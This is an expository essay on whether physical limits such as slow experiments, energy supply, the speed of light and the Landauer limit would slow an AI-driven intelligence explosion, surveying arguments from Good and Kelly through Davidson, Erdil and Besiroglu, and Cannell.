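# Whether physical limits, including the speed of light, constrain how fast an AI-driven technological transition can go

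## The question and the kinds of limit involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the work of science and engineering, and several AI companies hope it will eventually do most of that work. Technology might then advance much faster than it does now, since computer circuits switch far faster than nerve cells fire and a company can run many copies of one system at once. Physics sets some bounds on the pace. No signal travels faster than light, experiments and construction take time, and the energy and matter within reach are finite. People who study the subject disagree about how much these bounds would slow an AI-driven transition.

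If machines came to think a thousand times faster than people, technology would advance a thousand times faster only if everything else that goes into it sped up by the same factor. Such a machine would do a year of human thinking in just under nine hours, but a bacterial culture that takes a night to grow would still take a night. The pace of technology therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking, and on how far better thinking can shorten or replace the rest.

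### Good's argument and the three feedback loops

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back at least to 1959, when the British mathematician Irving John Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century,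 which didn't happen, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

Good's premises concern ability and leave out time. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumed the step can repeat, with one AI system building a second, the second building a third, and so on. The premises don't specify how long each round takes (Ord's "generation time") or how much each round gains. Good expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once. Parallel operation helps when a task can be split up, but it doesn't reduce serial time, which is the time taken by steps that must follow one another.

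Good's single loop contains several. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, separate three:

- In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, better training data and better ways to use computing power when a model runs.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work that companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML do now.
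- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

Physical limits constrain these loops to different degrees. A better training algorithm can run on existing chips, although testing it takes computer time. A new chip design has to be manufactured before anyone can use it. More chips require more factories and more electricity, and if robots are to do the building, they have to be built too. Writers call the wider version of this last process, in which automated factories and robots produce more of themselves, an industrial explosion. The software loop could therefore run quickly while the production loop runs slowly, and a limit on one loop may not affect another.

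### Linear, exponential and faster growth

The word "explosion" covers several kinds of growth. Ord starts from an equation that many models of the process share:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r is how strongly present capability feeds back into further improvement. If r is 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear, so A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and A multiplies by the same factor every year. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, or "singular", and A would reach infinity at a finite date.

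Ord adds a kind of growth between exponential and hyperbolic. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, A grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. The common equation leaves out this possibility because any growth faster than exponential in that equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

In the table below, each kind of growth starts at 1, with an initial rate of 10% a year. The hyperbolic column uses r = 2.

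| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | 5.57 | no finite value |
| 20 | 3 | 7.39 | 595 | no finite value |

The exponential column has a fixed doubling time of just under seven years. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

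Davidson and colleagues call it implausible that real progress would go to infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it would. A real process eventually reaches a limit and levels off, so the whole curve looks like a stretched S. Ord defends the singular models by arguing that they may still fit the steep part of the curve. That part may be brief but cover an enormous range of capability, as the last year of the hyperbolic column does.

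Past data can show that progress has sped up without showing which curve it follows. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data held out of the fit. Three of the measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering). But at year 5 in the table, the double exponential is at 1.91 and the hyperbola is at 2, and real measurements are seldom precise enough to distinguish such close values.

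### Ceilings, rate limits and sources of delay

A ceiling is a limit on how high a quantity can ever get, and a rate limit is a limit on how fast it can grow. Davidson and colleagues estimate a ceiling for software. They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and they think better software alone could raise it by about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They present this as a rough estimate, with a range of 9 to 17.

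Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings. If effective compute doubled every six months, software would reach that ceiling in about 22 years; if it doubled every month, in less than four. The height of the ceiling alone therefore doesn't determine how fast the climb would be. Even if the Sun's limited energy output must stop growth some day, that shows little about the next ten years. Nor does a distant ceiling mean that progress towards it would be quick, although it leaves growth more room to gather speed. Davidson and colleagues add that progress could slow long before it reached any physical ceiling, for instance because each further improvement became harder to find.

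Proposed constraints also differ in where they come from. Some are laws of physics that no ingenuity can change, such as the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics, which govern heat and energy. Others are the time it takes, with current engineering, to train a model or build a power station. Better engineering can shorten these times until they reach the minimum the physical process allows, and much of the disagreement is about how far current practice is from that minimum. A third group consists of delays that people choose or could change, such as permits, safety rules, committee schedules, and a company's decision to hold a product back.

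Developing a new medicine involves all of these kinds of limit. A trial has to run long enough for the drug to act in the body. The developers have to manufacture the drug and find patients, and a regulator has to review the results. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, which describes the AI company's work on the early stages of drug development, says that many aspects of speeding up the whole process depend more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on scientific capability. The total time it takes to develop a drug is therefore a poor measure of how long the biology takes, because it also includes policy and operational delays.

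Whether physical limits constrain the transition depends on the laws of physics and on how long engineering takes. Delays caused by human choice are relevant where people mistake them for physical or engineering limits. Human slowness still matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a thought experiment in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happened as it did, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A tenfold acceleration of technology would be roughly like this for people whose thinking had not sped up. In such a world, human institutions might fall behind technology and make worse decisions without slowing it at all.

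### Amdahl's law

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects the acceleration to be uneven across fields as well: greater in mathematics and computer science, where reasoning and simulation go a long way, and smaller in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A formula from computer engineering shows how much a slow remainder matters. Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it at a computing conference in 1967, to show how much a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster. If p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is the factor by which it speeds up, then

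speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If the original job takes one unit of time, the part that doesn't speed up still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new total time.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of seven years of thinking and three years of building and testing. If the thinking became 1,000 times faster, the seven years would shrink to about two and a half days, but the three years would remain. The whole project would go about 3.3 times faster, or 1/(0.3 + 0.0007). Infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 3.33, while thinking that was just ten times faster would already give 2.7. Approaching a thousandfold speed-up overall would require nearly all of the work to accelerate. Even if 99.9% of it became 1,000 times faster, the project would go only about 500 times faster.

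Some figures on real research are close to the invented ones. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with its AI system Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the study, researchers spend 28.6% of their working time collecting data, 27.6% on analysis, 16% on writing and 7.1% on forming ideas and hypotheses. If everything except data collection became 1,000 times faster, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of about 3.5. If only analysis, writing and forming ideas did, the speed-up would be about 2. Data collection is also where these scientists use AI least relative to the time it takes, accounting for 11.5% of the Claude sessions.

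These shares are only a rough guide to p, because they count hours of work, whereas the length of a project depends on elapsed time. An overnight culture takes up almost none of a researcher's hours, so they can understate the waiting. But some data collection consists of downloading files, which AI could speed up a great deal.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers take on larger problems. By his reasoning, the ten-year project would still take ten years, but its seven years of thinking would produce 7,000 years' worth of thought. Whether that is worth much more than the original project depends on what the extra thought can do. If it can find designs that need fewer tests, or ways to learn more from each test, the three years shrink too and 3.3 is too low. If the tests are indispensable, 3.3 is still right.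 In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of how academic scientists use OpenAI's ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) raise the same concern about present-day AI, that faster work on some tasks may do little for science overall while other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

### How much AI research AI does in late 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and are self-reported. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). That figure is for August, up from below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.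 To produce these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation. OpenAI claims "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

The share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds the work up. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he infers that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output,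 though some of his colleagues disagree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose main results the Indian Express reports, is the nearest thing to an outside check. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. Amdahl's law predicts a gap like the one between these two figures if part of the work did not speed up, but people may also overrate their own gains, and the benchmark figure covers a whole year in which most of the models were weaker. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Anthropic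 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes these conclusions hard for others to check. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged this in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

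## The view that the physical world will set a slow pace

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, where an AI system can set them up and read the results itself. Much of the rest of science and engineering depends on living cells, reactors, instruments and factories. Several writers have argued that these will keep an AI-driven transition slow, however fast machines think. They disagree about what would slow it, and some of the limits they describe have little to do with physics.

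### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this argument in 2008 in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He accepts that people will probably build a smarter-than-human AI, perhaps well before 2045, but he disputes a scenario in which it takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, a few hours later works out how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly imagines the AI arriving on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day.

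The scenario, he argues, rests on "a confusion between intelligence and work". He gives examples from three fields:

- No AI could find out how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data.
- No AI could think over the nuclear experiments of the past and arrive at working fusion power within a day.
- Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

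Researchers therefore have to gather new data, and in biology most experiments take what Kelly calls "calendar time", meaning days, months or years. A cell's metabolism runs at the same rate no matter who is studying it. Kelly expects computers to simulate cells one day, much faster than real cells live. But researchers would still have to check the simulations against real cells, and he argues that this would take as long as the processes in those cells take.

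Kelly's examples combine a lack of data with the slowness of collecting it, and the two have different consequences. Once laboratories have collected data, fast thinking can use them immediately. Protein folding, one of the steps in the scenario he mocks, is an example. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years. It had learned from about 170,000 structures worked out in laboratories over some fifty years.

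The essay is also more convincing against instant change than against fast change. Kelly hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and he rules out a flood of discoveries only in the first "minute, hour, day or year". His examples are consistent with a century of technology arriving in fifteen years, so they don't support his advice that readers need not worry about such a transition in their lifetimes.

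### Sandberg's list and the reply to it

Kelly names one kind of obstacle. The futurist Anders Sandberg drew up a longer list after a workshop on intelligence explosions, where some participants had been confident that AI would improve itself quickly and others that it would do so slowly. He asked the members of an email list which factor would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven:

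1. the rate of economic growth
2. the availability of investment
3. the gathering of empirical information, through experiments and contact with an environment
4. the complexity of software
5. the hardware that AI needs, compared with the hardware available
6. bandwidth
7. delays caused by the speed of light

Sandberg was asking a question and didn't claim that any of these would be decisive. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) went through the list and argued that none of them would be. They defined an intelligence explosion as a rise from human-level AI to AI with 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence, and measured its length from when an AI first became good enough to work in an AI research laboratory.

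Loosemore and Goertzel admit that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, however intelligent the experimenter, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month. But they doubt that anyone can tell in advance which experiments these are. For example, a clever enough experimenter studying how a chip forms might get the same information from a much smaller and quicker test, even if waiting for a silicon crystal to grow had seemed necessary.

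They also note that companies complain about scarce and expensive research staff, not about nature being too slow. Research today is short of scientists, since laboratories would use more of them if they were cheaper and easier to find. They argue that it would be an odd coincidence if laboratories had also reached the fastest possible way of doing experiments. If the number of scientists doubled, some of the newcomers would surely find quicker methods.

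This makes it likely that experiments could go faster than they do now, but it doesn't show that they could go a thousand times faster, as the upper end of their definition would require. It also wouldn't be a coincidence for a laboratory to be short of both scientists and equipment, because a well-run laboratory divides its budget so that a little more of either would help about equally.

They see hardware as a concern only at the start. If the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of such machines with a great effort, but not a million within two years, so the number of copies would grow slowly until costs fell. They argue that a machine built somewhat like a brain could speed up a thousandfold before bandwidth or the speed of light mattered, because brain cells exchange signals only about once a millisecond and electronic parts are much faster.

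They write that an AI a thousand times as intelligent as a person might deliver a thousand years of science and technology in one year, but they make the large assumption that the speed of physical experiments "did not become a significant factor within that range". Kelly objects that it would become one.

### Walsh on the limits of intelligence

Walsh (2016), a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, looks for limits in intelligence itself in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He points out that a thinking machine must obey the laws of physics, so it can't send a signal faster than light, know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly, or predict when a given atom will decay. But he concedes that these limits probably lie far above those of the human brain. He suggests that intelligence may also run into limits like those that emerge in complex systems.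 His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain sizes that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to such a limit, and little reason to think the limit is far above us.

This argument is about a ceiling, and Walsh doesn't estimate how high it is. His argument from diminishing returns has a similar gap, because it limits how much a system can improve but not how quickly. He writes that if each generation of an AI system improves by half as much as the one before, its intelligence will never get beyond double. Starting from 1, the system would gain a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, approaching 2 but never reaching it. If each generation took a month, however, the system would make 97% of the whole gain in five months.

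Walsh's point about computational complexity supports Kelly's view better. For some problems the work doubles with every element added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements. Walsh notes that AI can often use shortcuts that work well enough in practice, though he expects even these to fail on some problems. Where a physical system is this hard to simulate, running the experiment may remain the quickest way to learn what it does.

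He also doubted that an AI good at some task would therefore be good at improving its own learning methods, and thought people might have to program much of any superhuman AI themselves. That doubt is harder to defend now than it was in 2016, because Claude has reportedly taken part in Anthropic's own AI research.

### Vinding on the whole economy

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, thinks the usual picture of self-improving AI gives too much importance to the engineer. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from a 2016 book that he revised in 2024, describes new technology as the product of a huge system of tools in which human ingenuity is one component. He argues that if a million times as many agents were suddenly working on better software, other bottlenecks would soon appear, such as hardware production and energy, and removing those would mean advancing the entire economy. He therefore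 treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as the same question as whether the economy can.

Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses its computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers that design the next chips. It has improved its own tools this way for decades without runaway growth. The comparison has a weakness, because people were a slow part of Intel's loop throughout, and the question is what happens when AI replaces them. Vinding would answer that people were never the only slow part.

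In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding (2021) grants that the economy's growth rate has jumped before, but collects evidence against another jump. Economists mostly project slower growth, and the performance of the world's 500th-fastest supercomputer fell behind its old exponential trend after about 2010. He also wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had apparently stopped growing after 2018. That was wrong, and the largest runs have since grown more than a hundredfold.

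His most physical argument is about efficiency. Electric motors already convert about 90% of their input energy into useful work, and the best solar panels capture over 40% of the energy in sunlight. Even a perfect motor would be only 11% better, and a perfect panel at most two and a half times better. These limits are real, but they apply to each machine, and ten times as many motors can still do ten times the work. How much the limits affect growth therefore depends on how fast people or robots can build more machines and how much energy and material they can find.

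A slow economy also may not mean slow AI. An industry that uses 1% of the world's electricity could grow tenfold by outbidding other users, with no increase in the total supply. After another tenfold increase it would be using all the electricity, and Vinding's point would apply in full. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* casts doubt on growth far above 3% a year in a rich economy, but still predicts an intelligence explosion that will accelerate science. Even a bottleneck that strictly limits the eventual gain can allow a burst of growth. If automation could at most double an economy's output but did so in two years, the economy would grow by 41% a year for those two years.

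### The speed limits in "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and reject a fast takeoff. They allow that AI systems may keep improving rapidly. Their argument is about what has to happen before better systems change anything else, which they divide into four stages:

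- Developers improve what the models can do.
- Companies turn those abilities into products.
- Individual users learn what the products are good for.
- Organisations change their structures and working practices, and governments change laws.

Each stage has its own speed limit. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is only an invention. Someone has to build a legal research tool around it, and then law firms have to adopt the tool. In a conversation published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that the speed of adoption depends on how fast human behaviour can change. The last stage can be the slowest because it often requires people to act together. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it.

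In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that self-improving AI wouldn't change their forecast, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, and a system can't remove those by improving its own design. They also wrote that the field was nowhere close to such self-improvement. The 2026 figures from Anthropic and METR put that claim in doubt, but the argument about outside limits doesn't depend on it.

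Kapoor and Narayanan restated the view in May 2026, again listing the need to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation. They cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was still average and unemployment below 5%. A slow transition would produce these figures, but the early months of a fast one might too. They also narrowed the claim by making an exception for people who use AI to attack others, since they don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

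Hardly any of these limits are physical. Narayanan describes one that partly is in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, where he argues that AI has to learn by doing and cites self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. A car can gain experience of real traffic only as fast as that traffic moves. The other limits are delays caused by human habits and institutions. They could greatly slow the spread of AI through hospitals and law firms, but would matter much less in a laboratory or factory that AI and robots ran by themselves.

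### The argument as premises

Most of these writers rely on some version of one argument:

1. Technological progress needs several inputs, including thought, experiments, hardware, energy and users.
2. The scarcest input sets the pace, so more of the others adds little.
3. Physical inputs do not speed up when thinking does.

So if thought became very plentiful, technology would advance only as fast as the physical inputs allowed. The table shows which premises each author supports and which limits are physical.

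| Author | Premises supported | Physical limits | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 1, 2 and 3 | Slow experiments, need for large instruments | None |
| Sandberg | 1 (he asks which input is scarcest) | Experiments, hardware, bandwidth, speed of light | Economic growth, investment, software complexity |
| Walsh | None directly; he argues for ceilings and diminishing returns | Speed of light, quantum uncertainty | Computational complexity, limits of complex systems |
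| Vinding | 1 and 2, and 3 in part | Hardware production, energy, efficiency | Slowing innovation |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 1 and 2 | Learning from the physical world | Products, habits, workflows, regulation |

The premises don't establish how much faster technology could advance before physical resources became the scarcest input. If laboratories could handle fifty times as many good ideas as they now receive, technology could advance fifty times faster before experiments held it back. Loosemore and Goertzel's argument from coincidence addresses this gap.

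How much the scarcest input limits progress also depends on how well other inputs can replace it. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to progress today, and thinking increases a thousandfold while experiments stay the same. If every step forward needs a fixed amount of each, progress doesn't speed up at all. If the two take turns, as in Amdahl's law, progress becomes about twice as fast. If they multiply together, so that progress is proportional to the square root of thinking times experiments, it becomes about 32 times faster, and another hundredfold increase in thinking would make it ten times faster still. Economists call replacing one input with another substitution, and Kelly's examples assume that very little of it is possible.

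### Whether thought can save experiments

The main reply to the argument is that intelligence can reduce the need for whatever is scarce. Even if each experiment takes as long as ever, a better thinker may need fewer of them. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a night because the bacteria need that long to grow. A researcher who tests the compounds one at a time may need almost three years. One who mixes half of them in a single dish, sees whether the bacteria die, and keeps halving the group that must contain the right compound will find it in ten nights, provided that the compounds don't interfere with one another. Testing them all at once in 1,000 separate dishes would take one night, and a good enough theory might identify the right compound before any test.

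Even if the reply is right, some delay remains, because someone still has to spend a night confirming the answer. The reply is also stronger for some limits than for others. Better software can get more out of a fixed stock of chips, and better experimental design can do the same for a fixed number of laboratories. A collider is harder to do without, because there may be no smaller instrument that can reach the energies physicists want to study.

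Records of how long projects take could show which side is right. If thought can replace experiments, the number of experiments behind each result should fall as AI improves, and projects should keep getting shorter. If Kelly is right, projects will get shorter only until experiments take up nearly all of the time. The company complaints that Loosemore and Goertzel mention should also shift from the difficulty of finding researchers toward queues for equipment.

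Better scores on AI tests can't settle whether the physical world will set a slow pace. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, argues that the tasks easiest to measure are the least like complicated professional work. METR found no significant bottlenecks in Anthropic's AI research, but the experiments in that research run on computers.

Ageing, Kelly's example, would be a severe test because it takes decades to see how long treated people live. To save most of that time, researchers would need an early sign, perhaps a change in the blood, that reliably predicts how long someone will live. They might find one in the records of people who have already died, but they would still have to show that it also predicts lifespan in people who receive a new treatment.

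## The view that physical limits are too distant to slow a takeoff

Some writers argue that the laws of physics won't slow a takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, because the world's current energy use, computing and production are a tiny fraction of what those laws would ultimately allow. Writers who expect a slow transition mostly point to bottlenecks that exist today, such as laboratories and factories.

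### How far the economy is from physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as a rise in world output of at least 30% in a single year. One objection is that physics limits how much an economy can produce, or how quickly it can expand. They list several such limits:

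- the speed of light
- the conservation of energy
- Carnot's theorem, which caps the share of heat that an engine can turn into work
- the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information can cost
- the Bekenstein bound on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold
- Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that many physical limits will constrain growth in the far future, but argue that the economy is too far from them for any to matter this century. People use about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu think physics would allow computers on Earth to perform about 10^40 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) a year. They use an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^23 a year, so the computers could run 10^17 virtual workers, about ten million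 times the world's population. If each worker needed as much energy as a person uses now, there would still be enough for 1,000 to 10,000 times today's population.

The figure of 10^40 operations a year is given without a derivation, but it is easy to check. The Earth receives about 5.5 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. If all of it powered computers, they would need to do about 2 × 10^15 operations per joule to reach that figure, roughly 200 times as many as 2025 chips do. Chips at the Landauer limit might reach it with only about half the energy the world now uses.

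Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "very unlikely" that physical limits would block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 1% to 10%. They could not think of a plausible case in which a law of physics, rather than a shortcoming of engineering, stopped growth early on. They take the wider worry about scarce inputs such as land and energy more seriously. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their paper, calls this worry plausible because earlier accelerations of growth ran into obstacles fairly soon, but says that energy use could still expand a thousandfold and urban land about a hundredfold.

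The view that physical limits are too distant to slow a takeoff applies only to its early stages. An economy that grew by 30% a year would be 10,000 times larger after 35 years, and if its energy use grew at the same rate, it would be using as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Physical limits could therefore end explosive growth within a lifetime, but only after it had continued for decades.

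### The room for better software

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits, setting aside human constraints such as regulation. They estimated that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude.

The first part compares training an AI model with human learning. They estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. They assumed that GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote in February 2025, would need 10^29 operations to train, a guess based on the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were equally useful in both cases, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by that factor before it matched the brain.

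The second part covers how far software could surpass the brain. People spend only a small fraction of their time on focused study, and much of the material they learn from could be better. Evolution is also a blind search, and it had to work within the constraints of biology. Some people learn far better than others, which suggests that the typical brain is not the best possible. Davidson put the gain at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. Adding the five from the first part gives a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

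The weakest assumption is in the second part, because nobody has built a general learner more efficient than the brain that could be measured. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which presents a later model, uses a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, counted from the point at which AI can do AI research by itself. The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom, and the paper acknowledges "a fair amount of guesswork".

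### Better chips and the Landauer limit

For chips, Davidson and colleagues measure progress by the number of operations per joule of energy. The figure was about 10^13 when they wrote. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the present kind of chip could improve about 200-fold, or roughly two orders of magnitude. To find out how much further other kinds of chip could go, they use the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961:

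E = kT ln 2

Here E is the least heat a computer can give off when it erases one bit, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. Erasure sets a bit that could be 0 or 1 to 0, so two possible states become one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't shrink, so the surroundings must gain states by absorbing heat.

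At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. A colder computer would need less energy per erasure, but on Earth a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases eight bits. Davidson and colleagues assume ten, to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule by ten gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. This is three million times the 2025 figure, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to six.

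The ten-bit figure is the weakest assumption here. A conventional circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, and if most of them erased a bit, the ceiling would be one or two orders of magnitude lower. The Landauer limit is also the minimum energy for very slow erasure, and fast erasure takes more.

Reversible computing could raise the ceiling. If a computer adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, the numbers can't be recovered from it. If the computer also keeps one of the numbers, the other can be worked out, so no information is lost and the Landauer limit doesn't apply. The leftover numbers would pile up, but the computer could copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear them. In principle, an operation could then dissipate far less energy than kT ln 2. The physicist David Wolpert doubts that this would save energy in practice. In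 Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he said that contemporary statistical physicists see logically reversible computing as a non-starter. Davidson and colleagues mention it as a possible extra and don't count it in their six.

Other bounds are much further away. Bremermann's limit, mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant, allows about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of computer. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could do at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, and only by using its entire mass as energy. A kilowatt of 2025 chips does about 10^16 operations per second, which is below Lloyd's limit by a factor of more than 10^34.

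Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, cites Bremermann and Lloyd in answering Walsh's argument from physical limits. Yampolskiy agrees that such limits exist but writes that they "may be far beyond our capacity to get to them in practice", in which case they would not affect whether people saw an intelligence explosion. Walsh had already conceded much the same.

### More chips and the combined estimate

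The last source of growth is the number of chips, which Davidson and colleagues estimate from the energy available to run them. Data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity when they wrote, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that, so AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of all electricity. They suppose this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Together these allow a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the energy the Sun gives off would add about nine more.

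The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 | Software can learn far more efficiently than the brain |
| Better chips | 6 | 19 | An operation need erase only about ten bits |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | 5 | 24 | Solar power can supply 3,000 times today's energy |
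| More chips, with energy collected in space | 9 | 33 | Collectors can capture the Sun's whole output |

The range for software alone would put Earth's total between 20 and 28. Effective compute is also an input, and ten times as much of it doesn't make an AI ten times as capable.

Effective compute for training AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. At that rate, it would take 24 years to reach physical limits that are 24 orders of magnitude away. To reach them during a two-year takeoff, effective compute would have to grow by 12 orders of magnitude a year.

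### The dispute over the efficiency of the brain

Jacob Cannell, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that hardware has much less room to improve. If the brain were a million times less energy-efficient than the practical limits allow, computers could improve by that factor after matching it. That might take two decades at the usual pace, but an intelligence explosion could make it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limits, a machine that matches it has little room left to improve, and a sudden jump is less likely.

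Cannell's case depends on how much energy reliable bits and wiring need. A switch that used only the Landauer minimum would be wrong almost half the time, and he estimates that a reliable bit needs about 50 times that energy. He also models a wire as a row of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which uses some energy when a bit passes through it. This model predicts 10 to 100 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit for each millimetre of wire, close to what the wires in real chips use. Brains also consist mostly of wiring, and Cannell concludes that a brain, which runs on about 10 watts, is within roughly an order of magnitude of the energy limit for a computer of its size.

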